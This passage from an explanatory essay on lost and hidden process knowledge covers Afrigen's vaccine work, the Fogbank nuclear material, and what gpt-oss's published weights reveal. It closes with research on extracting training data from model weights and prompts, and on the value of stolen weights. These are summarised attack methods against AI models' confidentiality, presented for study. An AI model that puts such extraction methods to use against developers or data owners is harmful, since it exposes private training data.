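Missing process knowledge explains only part of this delay. Moderna's recipe would have spared Afrigen much of the first seven months' work, and probably more of the work after that, because a mixing method that works in a small flask may not work in a large tank. Terblanche said in 2022 that the steps would stay the same at full scale and that scaling them up was the challenge.

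Afrigen would have had to fit out its building in any case. In early 2022 the facility was about 60 percent ready and still needed electrical work, ventilation and air conditioning. Terblanche said the regulator also needed a higher WHO rating before it could inspect the plant, and WHO was still assessing the regulator.

Patents did not stop the research, because South African law allows a company to develop a patented product as far as the last stage of clinical trials, though not to sell it. But patents made the vaccine's commercial future uncertain. Moderna had filed 17 international applications, which could obstruct competitors until 2041, and it could decide when to start enforcing its patents again. A Covid-19 vaccine was also becoming harder to test, because more and more people had already had the disease or a vaccine.

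These causes overlap. A manufacturer has to show that it can control its process to get a certificate, so Afrigen spent some of the approval time learning how to make the vaccine. Moderna's refusal also denied Afrigen more than know-how, since a license would have settled the patent question and might have let the company rely on a process that regulators elsewhere had already accepted. Still, a laboratory batch took seven months and a certified plant took more than four years, which suggests that working out how to make the vaccine was not the main obstacle.

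Money is now the bigger problem. South Africa, the European Commission and several other governments supported the hub, but Cullinan reports that its products will probably cost more than those of large, established companies, and they will need buyers. Afrigen's 15 partners, in countries including Brazil, India and Nigeria, are using what they learned from the hub to work on products for cancer, dengue and foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. Wits University's *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa’s public health independence* (2026) describes a lipid that Wits researchers made from waste cashew shells. It could reduce the dependence on foreign patents, but so far they have tested it only in preclinical work.

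The hub planned for Biovac, a partly state-owned company in Cape Town, to scale up Afrigen's process and produce the vaccine commercially. Biovac is building a plant that it expects to finish by 2028. According to *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility* (Burger, 2026), the plant will start with a cholera vaccine, followed by vaccines for polio, pneumonia and meningitis.

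## Fogbank, a material whose own makers lost the process

Afrigen had to work out how to make its vaccine because the companies that already knew would not share their methods. In the 2000s the United States government had similar trouble with Fogbank, the code name for a material it had made itself in the 1980s and used in some nuclear warheads. Fogbank's composition and purpose are classified, but official accounts describe how the government stopped making it and at first failed when it tried to start again.

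### Stopping production and starting again

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The work required new Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office report, the makers had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The plant at the Y-12 site in Tennessee had stopped work in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant, once used to make test quantities, was still standing.

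NNSA could draw on plenty of the original material because the old W76s were still in service. Staff also reconstructed the process from historical records, according to *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone quotes the article in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

The agency recognized from the beginning that Fogbank was one of the program's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to practice in the pilot plant until then. It also considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea in 2000, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. NNSA's own review of another warhead program warned that having made something once often does not guarantee being able to make it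 again.

NNSA had better reasons to prefer the original material. Computer simulations could not yet show that a substitute would behave exactly like it, and the Navy wanted a material that had already worked in nuclear tests. Engineers who copy a jet engine can run the copy to see whether it works, but NNSA could not explode a warhead to try out a new material, because the United States had stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992.

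GAO found that NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 and then moved the money to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004, and the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they did less pilot work than planned. The new plant, the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in 30 years, opened about a year late because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and because NNSA imposed stricter safety requirements late in the project. The delay halved the time for relearning the process.

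In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, and it again considered using a substitute. It still missed the September deadline. NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008 and completed the first refurbished W76 that September.

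### The missing impurity

According to the Los Alamos article, the new Fogbank did not meet the requirements because the new plant purified its starting material more thoroughly than the old plant had. This removed more of an impurity that had affected the finished product.

The original makers did not know they needed the impurity, so they never deliberately controlled it. They had seen production failures similar to the later ones, which suggests they did not fully understand their own process. Once the new team understood what the impurity did, it began to keep the amount at a set level.

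A factory could depend on something like this for years without noticing. Suppose a paint maker accepts pigment with up to 1 percent of some impurity, and the supplier's pigment always contains about half a percent. Every delivery passes inspection and the paint sticks well. Then a new supplier sends pigment with almost none of the impurity. It also passes, but the paint peels. The old inspection records are no help, because the maker set a maximum for the impurity and never thought of setting a minimum.

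Analyzing Fogbank, like analyzing steel, could not have shown whether an impurity was deliberate. Asking the makers would not have settled whether it mattered, since they would presumably have called it contamination. If the impurity left a trace in the finished material, a copier who knew nothing about the process but tried to reproduce every detail of the sample might have avoided NNSA's mistake.

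Intel dealt with unknown causes by copying a working factory down to its pipes and hoses. NNSA could not do the same, because the original plant was gone and the new one had to meet modern health and safety requirements.

### What the delay cost

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to fixing the production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the Texas plant that assembles the warheads on standby and maintaining its technicians' skills. Some retellings give the total as $92 million, apparently because they count the $23 million for the substitute twice.

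These sums are small for a nuclear weapons program. The overrun was roughly 2 percent of NNSA's 2009 estimate for the whole W76 refurbishment, which was about $3.1 billion, though the comparison is loose because the agency kept changing what its estimates covered. Because of the delay, the Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads and wait until April 2009, a year longer than planned, to start exchanging them for refurbished ones.

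GAO blamed much of this on management, pointing out that the new plant and the first warhead were both about a year late. That criticism is fair about the schedule, but opening the plant on time would not have put the impurity back. The staff would have faced the same problem with another year to solve it, which might have been enough.

In an August 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the work harder. The agency was defending its reputation, and its denial fits poorly with the auditors' finding about records. But NNSA was right in the narrow sense that it could not have forgotten the impurity's role,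 because nobody had known about it.

### Secret, tacit and unknown

The Fogbank case separates three reasons a copier may lack process knowledge. Some of it is secret, meaning somebody could write it down but keeps it from outsiders, as Moderna did with the ratios of the fats in its vaccine. Some is tacit, and people usually pass it on by working together. Some is unknown to everyone, including the people who run the process successfully.

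Secret knowledge can be stolen as a document or published. Tacit knowledge can't, but a rival can get it by hiring the people who have it, as Soviet rocket engineers did in Germany. Neither method works for knowledge that nobody has. A spy could have read every Fogbank record and interviewed all the retired staff without finding an instruction to keep the impurity.

People can pass on a method without knowing everything that makes it work. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how physicists learn to repeat each other's experiments, called this "unrecognized knowledge" in a 2001 paper. A visitor to a laboratory may pick up a habit from the host without either of them realizing that it matters. Similarly, a factory that bought the same feed material and purified it by the old method could have made good Fogbank without anyone learning why it was good.

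The boundary with tacit knowledge is blurry. An operator might notice that some deliveries work better than others and learn to prefer them without being able to say how they differ. That operator would have tacit knowledge of an effect whose cause was still unknown, and might have saved NNSA a good deal of time.

These differences affect what an organization should preserve. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how its National Security Research Center preserves knowledge and how it is changing the way the laboratory teaches people about weapons. Archives keep what somebody wrote down, and teaching can pass on some of the skill. Keeping samples of the raw materials and half-finished products would also help guard against losing parts of the process that nobody understands, because the finished product may not show what went into it.

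### MacKenzie and Spinardi on uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, contrary to what people often say. They drew on the history of nuclear programs and on interviews with weapons designers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgment. Computer programs can simulate an explosion, but only imperfectly, so designers have to judge how far to trust the simulations. They learn this by designing weapons, seeing test results and working with more experienced colleagues. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, that judgment would disappear even if every document survived. A country that later wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them to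 some extent rather than just copy the old ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on testing could also cause some of this loss, even if countries kept their weapons.

They pointed out that later countries did not build their first bombs faster than the United States, although they knew a bomb was possible. The American wartime project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, despite detailed information from spies, and Britain took more than five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This is weak evidence that tacit knowledge is important, because both countries had fewer resources and had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material.

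Fogbank is a closer test of what happens when practice stops, because the same country made the same product both times. After less than 20 years without regular production, a rich government that had records and the finished material could not immediately make it again. Much of the difficulty fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since the experienced staff had gone and NNSA had to set aside two years to relearn a process it had once run routinely.

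But the impurity is a poor example of lost tacit knowledge, because the old staff never had that knowledge. If they had stayed and moved into the new plant, the failed batches might have puzzled them just as much. Continuous production could still have prevented the failure, because the factory would have had no occasion to change the purification. Its workers would have gone on making good Fogbank without understanding it. Stopping a process can therefore lose more than its workers' skills, which strengthens the case that weapons knowledge depends on practice.

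### How much harm the loss did

NNSA did make Fogbank again, and in an August 2009 statement it called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product." NNSA has an interest in saying so, but it used the material in the refurbished W76s and delivered the last of those warheads in 2018, according to The War Zone. The new team also understood the impurity, which the original makers had not.

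Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and concludes that NNSA only needed to give the problem some emphasis. The group favors disarmament and was answering people who had cited Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads, so both sides were using the story to support their positions. The group's view has some support. NNSA had interrupted the pilot work for lack of money, and it solved the problem about a year after making it a priority. Money and attention were necessary, but somebody also had to find out what was wrong. The first six months of that effort failed to produce usable material in time, and the staff were building on years of earlier work.

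The search was almost certainly shorter because NNSA knew Fogbank could be made. When researchers fail to make a new material, they may not know whether they have made a mistake or are attempting something impossible. NNSA knew that an earlier plant had succeeded with older equipment, so it had good reason to keep looking for what it was doing differently. It could also compare each new batch with original material. This is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about uninvention, since reinventing something can be easier than inventing it the first time.

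NNSA had less success with a plastic for another weapon, the B61 bomb, which it was refurbishing in the same years. It no longer made the original plastic and tried to develop a better one, at an added cost of $11 million. GAO reports that the agency could not produce a substitute that both held the required shape and worked under all the specified conditions. Then the military dropped a requirement from the 1960s that no longer matched how it would use the bomb, and the original plastic became acceptable again. NNSA salvaged the plastic from other B61s it was dismantling, so it did not have to learn how to make it. The supply was limited to what the old bombs contained, which was enough partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to be refurbished by about two-thirds.

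## What OpenAI's published gpt-oss weights show

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two AI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone may download, run and change them. OpenAI did not release the training data or most of the training recipe, so users are in roughly the same position as the Soviet engineers with the B-29. They have a complete working example, but its maker will not explain how to build another.

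### What the download contains

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The gpt-oss tokenizer, the table used to cut text into tokens, has 201,088 entries. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, represents each token as a list of 2,880 numbers called an embedding. The list passes through 36 layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. First, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a small matrix called the router picks four of 128 "experts", separate blocks of weights, to process the token further. After the last layer, another matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

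OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer, a template for formatting conversations and a license, but no training data or training code. The configuration file gives most of the dimensions above, as documented in Hugging Face's *GptOss*. The number of rows and columns in each weight matrix also shows many of them.

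The published weights make some errors easy to catch. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) reported that the model used 12 of 64 experts and that OpenAI had not described how it chose them. Anyone with the file can count 128 experts in each layer. OpenAI did explain the choice in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the weights. The router scores each expert, and the four with the highest scores process the token.

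### Counting the weights in a layer

The attention step uses two main matrices. *GPT-OSS*, a set of slides that goes through the model's code, gives their sizes as 2,880 by 5,120 and 4,096 by 2,880. One layer's attention step therefore has

2,880 × 5,120 + 4,096 × 2,880 = 26,542,080

weights. Over 36 layers that comes to about 0.96 billion, the same figure that OpenAI gives.

Each expert has two matrices, 5,760 by 2,880 and 2,880 by 2,880, with about 24.9 million weights in total. With 128 experts in each of 36 layers, the experts hold 114.66 billion weights. Adding the routers and some short lists of numbers brings this to OpenAI's figure of 114.71 billion, about 98 percent of the whole model. Only four experts in each layer process any one token, so the model uses about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights per token.

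The attention step divides its work among parallel units called heads. The sizes of the two matrices fit either 64 heads that handle 64 numbers each or 32 heads that handle 128 each. Each layer also has a separate list with one number per head, and that list has 64 numbers, so there must be 64 heads. Investigators of the Kirin phone chip settled the spacing of its printed lines in a similar way.

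Other features are set in the configuration and are not directly visible in the weights. These include the use of four experts per token and the 128-token attention window in every other layer. The model would still run with different settings, though its answers would probably get worse.

OpenAI published the settings along with working code, but a thief who took only the weights of a secret model might have to guess the settings. Contributors to the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* thought the weights file would at least give the sizes of the matrices and probably useful names for them. The thief could then try the standard options for everything else and see which worked best. One contributor put the effort at between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was, but thought the situation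 unrealistic because anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal important parts of the code too.

The download also shows that the expert weights are stored in a format called MXFP4, in which each weight takes four bits and each group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. With nearly everything else at 16 bits, the model should take up about 65 gigabytes, which matches its actual size. OpenAI says it did the model's later training with the expert weights already rounded to this format. Someone with only the file could not easily tell whether the weights were rounded then or at the very end.

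### What OpenAI reports and what it leaves out

For other facts about the training, users have to take OpenAI's word. The company reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about three months on a thousand chips. It trained the model on "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous material, especially about biological weapons. The model's knowledge stops in June 2024.

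OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), adds that the training text was mostly English. It gives the rough order of stages as general training, fine-tuning, and then a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's better answers. The model card's abstract (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) also mentions distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, but does not name the other model.

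A user can check the model's stated knowledge cutoff by asking it about events from 2023, 2024 and 2025, although the exact date may be unclear because people keep writing about an event for months afterward. The stated computing hours are harder to check, because OpenAI could have used slower software, spent twice as many hours and ended up with the same file.

The configuration suggests that OpenAI first trained the model on shorter passages and extended its range later. It gives an original text length of 4,096 tokens and a stretching factor of 32, which multiply to the 131,072 tokens the finished model accepts. Other settings are less reliable evidence of how OpenAI trained the model. Hugging Face lists 0.02 as the spread of the random starting weights, but that may just be the software's default.

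Neither the download nor OpenAI's documents show where the training text came from or how much OpenAI used from each source. They also leave out the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of updates, the specific problems used in reinforcement learning and the experiments that failed. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* has blank entries for training data and training code, and notes that the license covers only the weights.

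OpenAI probably gave away little that its competitors could use. Goldman quotes Aleksa Gordić, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who said the release would help outside developers while minimizing the leak of intellectual property. She also cites Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who said OpenAI had built the models only from publicly known components. Patel's claim seems right for the architecture, since the model card cites earlier published work for nearly every part of it.

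OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had used its most advanced training techniques, although Goldman's article also suggests that it avoided proprietary ones. "Most advanced" is vague, and the company had a product to promote. But if OpenAI's claim is true, it was willing to publish weights produced by its secret methods, presumably because it thought outsiders could not recover the methods from the weights.

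### Copying without rebuilding

A user with a one-gigabit internet connection could download the 65 gigabytes of weights in about nine minutes. A standard checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, would then confirm that the copy matched the original bit for bit. Copying the file doesn't require guessing tolerances or raising yield, as copying a chip does. Intel could not make two chips exactly alike even by matching its factories' pipes and hoses.

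Copying a model is a separate task from rebuilding it, whereas for the bombers, engines and drugs the two were nearly the same. Someone can copy gpt-oss without knowing how OpenAI trained it, and the copy doesn't help them train another model from raw text. For the same reason, OpenAI loses control of the model once it publishes the weights, and it acknowledges that it cannot revoke access or add safeguards to copies that people already have.

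Running the model takes suitable hardware and instructions. The larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI trained it on conversations in a special layout that marks who wrote each message and separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. The company considers this layout critical for getting good results and published it along with the weights. This is knowledge of how to operate the product, like the contents of a printing press manual.

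People can also change the model without knowing how it was trained. Fine-tuning shows the model new examples and adjusts the existing weights a little after each batch. The program can calculate which small changes would improve the answers using only the current weights and the new examples. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity tasks to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The altered model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both areas, even though OpenAI's staff had better training software than most attackers would.

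Engineers outside OpenAI have removed some of the experts from gpt-oss-120b and trained the rest further. Their version has 88 billion parameters and produces up to 1.63 times as much text per second on the same machine. Some improvements are therefore possible without the original training recipe, because the engineers could measure the effect of removing parts of the model without knowing why OpenAI had included them.

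### Visible numbers, mostly unexplained

Someone who runs gpt-oss can follow an answer through every layer, record which experts the router selected and repeat each multiplication. This still leaves most of the model's behavior unexplained. When the model solves an algebra problem, the complete record contains billions of multiplications, and very few of them correspond to a step a mathematician would recognize.

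Nobody designed the individual weights in gpt-oss. The training program adjusted them to improve the model's results and left no record of what each one was for. This makes the model harder to analyze than a computer chip. Engineers design a chip's circuits for particular purposes, so an analyst can group transistors into gates, and gates into an adder or a block of memory. Researchers have worked out what some small parts of language models do, but OpenAI can't fully explain its own model, just as Fogbank's makers did not know that they needed an impurity.

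Some design choices are equally hard to interpret. For example, the code limits some of the numbers inside each expert to between −7 and 7. In the model card, OpenAI calls this part of the design unconventional but does not explain it. Someone who wanted to improve the architecture would not know whether OpenAI chose 7 after careful experiments or because it was the first value that worked.

### What the token embeddings suggest about the training text

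The weights might still contain some evidence about the data. In September 2025 Lennart Finke looked for it in the embeddings, the lists of 2,880 numbers that stand for tokens. He measured the length of each list in the geometric sense:

length = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₂₈₈₀²)

About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, with lengths around 2. Most were reserved slots and codes that normal text rarely or never contains. Finke concluded that they had probably not occurred in training. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Training can also change a token's embedding in other ways when the token appears in the text, but the embedding of a token that never appears would only shrink.

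Among English tokens, words such as "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover" had the longest embeddings, with lengths of up to 247. Finke suggested that OpenAI might have ended training with reinforcement learning on coding problems, so that the embeddings of words common in that work were updated last. He also suggested that training might make unusually large changes to the embeddings of words used in reasoning, and the lengths alone do not show which explanation is right.

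The non-English tokens with the longest embeddings included fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and a surprising number of Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. The program that built the tokenizer gives common strings their own entries, so the text it used must have contained a lot of Chinese spam. But a company can build its tokenizer from one collection of text and train its models on another, so this does not show what the models learned from.

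To test that, Finke asked five OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models, to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens and name the language. He asked about each token four times. The model receives each phrase as a single entry number rather than as separate characters, so it has to have learned what that number means to translate it. GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 of the tokens and wrong all four times on 19. Finke inferred that its training text had included the phrases it recognized.

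One reader of the analysis objected that the length of an embedding is an uncertain proxy, because many features of training affect it. The reader recommended ablations, which means training models with one setting changed at a time to see how the lengths respond. The reader also pointed out that the argument about unused tokens depends on a particular kind of weight decay and on the model having separate tables for reading tokens and for scoring the next one. If a single table did both jobs, training would keep changing the embeddings even of tokens that never appeared.

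The download contains separate embedding and unembedding tables, according to Hugging Face. This matches the parameter count, since 201,088 × 2,880 × 2 gives the 1.16 billion weights that OpenAI lists for them. The kind of weight decay used in training remains unknown.

How much an embedding shrank during training depends on its starting size, which is unknown. If its numbers started with a typical size of 1, its length was about 54 and must have shrunk 27-fold to reach 2. If they started at 0.037, the length was already 2 and the embedding need not have shrunk at all. With the 0.02 in the configuration, the length would have started at about 1.1, so shrinking could not explain the result. Finke noted that the amount of shrinkage could give an estimate of the number of training updates, but only for someone who knew the learning rate, because a high rate over fewer updates has the same effect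 as a low rate over more.

These objections weaken the conclusions Finke drew from length, such as the order of the training stages. They weaken his inference about GPT-5 much less, because he used length only to choose which tokens to test, and the evidence came from GPT-5's own answers. GPT-5 shares most of its tokenizer with gpt-oss, and the table of tokens was already public, so the weights mainly made it quicker to find tokens to test.

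The test is convincing evidence only that the phrases it identified appeared in GPT-5's training data. A model would have trouble translating an indivisible token correctly four times out of four if the token had never appeared in its training. The test doesn't show how often the phrases appeared or where OpenAI got them. Finke found that tokens with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub were more likely to be recognized, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. Some of those results were spam, and others were lists of phrases for content filters to block. GPT-5 could therefore have learned some phrases that originated on adult websites even if OpenAI never used such a site as a source.

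### Having the weights and having the know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares the theft of weights with the theft of algorithmic insights. The report uses this term for new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways of cleaning data, training models and running finished models, but not the weights or the raw data.

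Someone who steals the weights of a leading model can use it at once, without doing any research. Stolen research insights don't provide a working model, but the thief can apply them to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have made every model it trained later more useful.

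Insights are worth much less to someone who can't act on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that using a training recipe requires computing power, data and skilled engineers, though a thief without these could still sell it. The Soviet Union likewise could not use what its spies had learned about quiet submarine propellers. Using copied weights requires far less. A small company can run gpt-oss-120b on one rented chip, but the 2.1 million chip-hours needed to train it would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, not counting failed attempts.

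Insights can also keep their value longer than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate had continued, developers could have matched gpt-oss with about a quarter of the computing by December 2026, 16 months after its release. The file would not have improved in that time, but a group that understood the methods could have kept building on them. Methods also go out of date, and rivals sometimes discover them independently.

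This comparison rests on reasoning and expert judgment rather than on measured thefts. Weights and insights also overlap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. They count architectural designs as insights, and gpt-oss reveals almost all of its architecture. Its methods of choosing data and rewarding good answers are also insights, but they are much harder to find in the weight file. A thief would therefore learn more from the weights of a company whose lead came from an unusual architecture than from those of a company whose lead came from its data and training.

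## Experiments that recover training data and recipes from weights

The analysis of gpt-oss's token embeddings turned up hints about its training text, but most of them had more than one explanation. The same difficulty arises in a model with a single weight. Suppose someone fits a straight line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, to a few data points. The usual method, least squares, picks the *w* that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, which works out to

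*w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) give *w* = (2 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 2. The points (1, 0) and (2, 5) give (0 + 10)/(1 + 4), which is also 2. Someone who has only the weight can't tell which pair produced it, or how many points there were, since adding more points on the line *y* = 2*x* leaves *w* unchanged. They also can't tell whether the line fits well. The line passes through both points in the first pair but misses the points in the second by 2 and 1.

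Unlike *w* = 2, a large model can provide evidence of some of its training data, because it has enough weights to memorize particular texts and can sometimes reproduce them. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data.

### How much text a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage capacity of GPT-style models. They trained the models on random data, which has no patterns, so a model could get better at predicting it only by memorizing it. The amount stored rose as they added data, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

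The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar test with random labels on small models, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. If 3.6 bits held for gpt-oss-120b, its 116.8 billion weights could store about 53 gigabytes. OpenAI trained it on trillions of tokens, and even two trillion, at about four characters each, would come to 8 terabytes, roughly 150 times as much.

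Compression would narrow the gap between the amount of training text and what the weights can hold, but a model also needs its weights for grammar, facts and general skills. Morris and colleagues found that once a model reached its capacity, it memorized less of each text and began to generalize. The weights of a large model can therefore contain some of its training text but nowhere near all of it.

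### Rebuilding images from small classifiers

In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues rebuilt recognizable training images from the weights of small networks that sort pictures into two classes. Their method uses a mathematical result about certain simple networks. If training goes on long enough, the weights settle, apart from their overall scale, into a sum with one term for each training image near the boundary between the classes:

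*θ* = Σ *λᵢ yᵢ* ∇Φ(*xᵢ*)

Here *θ* stands for all the weights, *yᵢ* is +1 or −1 depending on the class of image *xᵢ*, and *λᵢ* is how much that image counts. ∇Φ(*xᵢ*) describes how the network's output for the image responds to a small change in each weight. An attacker knows *θ*, starts with invented images, and adjusts them and the *λᵢ* until the two sides of the equation match.

But Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that many sets of images can satisfy the equation. If two images of the same class switch on the same neurons, the equation depends only on their weighted total, so a single image between them fits just as well. An attacker can also split one image into two and still satisfy the equation. For two-layer networks whose training images don't vary in every possible direction, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

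Haim's method worked in practice because it also used knowledge of the images, such as the range of values a pixel can take. When Refael and colleagues weakened this knowledge, the reconstructions moved away from the real images.

How much a network reveals about its training data also depends on its optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) trained small classifiers on 500 images with three common optimizers and attacked each classifier with a version of the method suited to its optimizer. In the main experiments, the reconstructions were closest to real images for Muon, rougher for SGD and mostly unrecognizable for Adam. With Adam, the equation retains only which weights are largest and whether they are positive or negative, which is too little to determine the images. Whether Muon or SGD gave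 closer reconstructions depended on the network's design and the number of images. The attacker also has to know which kind of optimizer the developer used.

This approach doesn't carry over to text, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the match improves, but can't make a similarly small change to a word.

### Finding text that would train as well

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoided this problem by choosing from existing texts instead of inventing new ones. They focused on fine-tuning data, which often take up less than a gigabyte. Their hypothetical attacker has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and a program to run the model, and knows the optimizer and the number of training steps. The goal was to find texts, not necessarily the originals, that would train the base model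 as well as the originals had, much as a biosimilar maker looks for a process that gives an equivalent drug.

Training on a text pushes each weight slightly up or down. The SELECT method compares that push with the change that fine-tuning actually made. The fine-tuned model first labels every text in a large public collection, for example as sports or business. SELECT then calculates the push from each labeled text at several points on a straight line between the old and new weights, because a text that helps early in training may not help later. To save computing, it uses only the model's last layer and compresses each push to 4,096 numbers. It then builds a set by repeatedly adding the text that best lines up the combined push with the actual change.

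Scoring the texts separately works badly because it can select texts that duplicate each other. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight by 2 and another by 1. Two nearly identical texts each push the first weight up by 1, and a third text pushes the second weight up by 1. The two similar texts score highest, but they leave the second weight unchanged, so the angle between their combined push and the actual change is 27 degrees. Combining one of them with the third text reduces the angle to 18 degrees.

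For the main tests, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 texts. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the real fine-tuning set, and the researchers retrained the base model on the chosen passages. The retrained model sorted news into four topics with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the model trained on the real data.

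On harder tasks, SELECT closed less of the gap. With SELECT, the model scored 60 percent at sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, compared with 40 percent with random passages and 88 percent with the real data. At judging whether film reviews were positive, where guessing would score 50 percent, it scored 64, 55 and 81 percent respectively. The model did better than guessing even with random passages, presumably because the fine-tuned model had labeled them and its labels passed on part of what it had learned.

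Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models on general web documents. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. For the model with 3 billion weights, texts chosen with SELECT gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. For the model with 1 billion weights, comparing the weights added almost nothing, since SELECT gave 2.61 and simply picking texts with low perplexity gave 2.63.

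The texts SELECT chose were not much like the originals. On the news task, the researchers measured a distance in meaning of 1.07 between the two sets, compared with 1.11 for random passages and, in a separate check, 0.685 for real training examples. SELECT thus covered perhaps a tenth of the distance from random text to the real data, although it closed nearly two-thirds of the gap in accuracy.

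SELECT's results depended heavily on the collection of texts it chose from. With 100,000 candidate texts, it reached 79 percent on the news task when they came from Wikipedia, but only 36 percent when they were film reviews. If developers had taken some of their fine-tuning data from public sources, an attacker might find the actual texts this way. When Morris and colleagues mixed real training examples into the collection, the results improved as the share of real examples rose.

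### Prompting a model with its own chat format

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to write out their actual training data. The attacker needs only the finished weights and control over the exact input text. Developers usually introduce the chat format after the general training on web text, so a model may associate the format's markers with the examples from that later stage.

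The researchers gave the model only two markers, one for the start of a text and one that opens the user's turn. The model then wrote a question and usually answered it. The researchers repeated this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, whose developer had published its training data as well as its weights, and compared the results with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of the model's later training.

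Barbero and colleagues compared texts by meaning, using a separate model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a similarity score near 1 means a very close match. They looked up the best match for each generated text and counted the text as memorized if the match scored above 0.95, a threshold they picked by hand after looking at examples.

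One generated arithmetic problem had the same numbers and answer as a training example, but most of the wrong options were different. Its similarity to the training example was 0.986 by meaning and 0.699 letter by letter, so a letter-by-letter comparison with the usual cutoff of 0.9 would have missed the match. Barbero and colleagues estimate that letter-by-letter comparison undercounts the extracted data by at least a factor of ten.

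Whether such matches count as recovered data depends on their use. In another match, the generated problem was about a girl who was 54 inches tall and had a brother, where the training example had 55 inches and a sister. The difference would hardly matter to a rival who wants practice problems, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to prove that a developer had copied a particular document.

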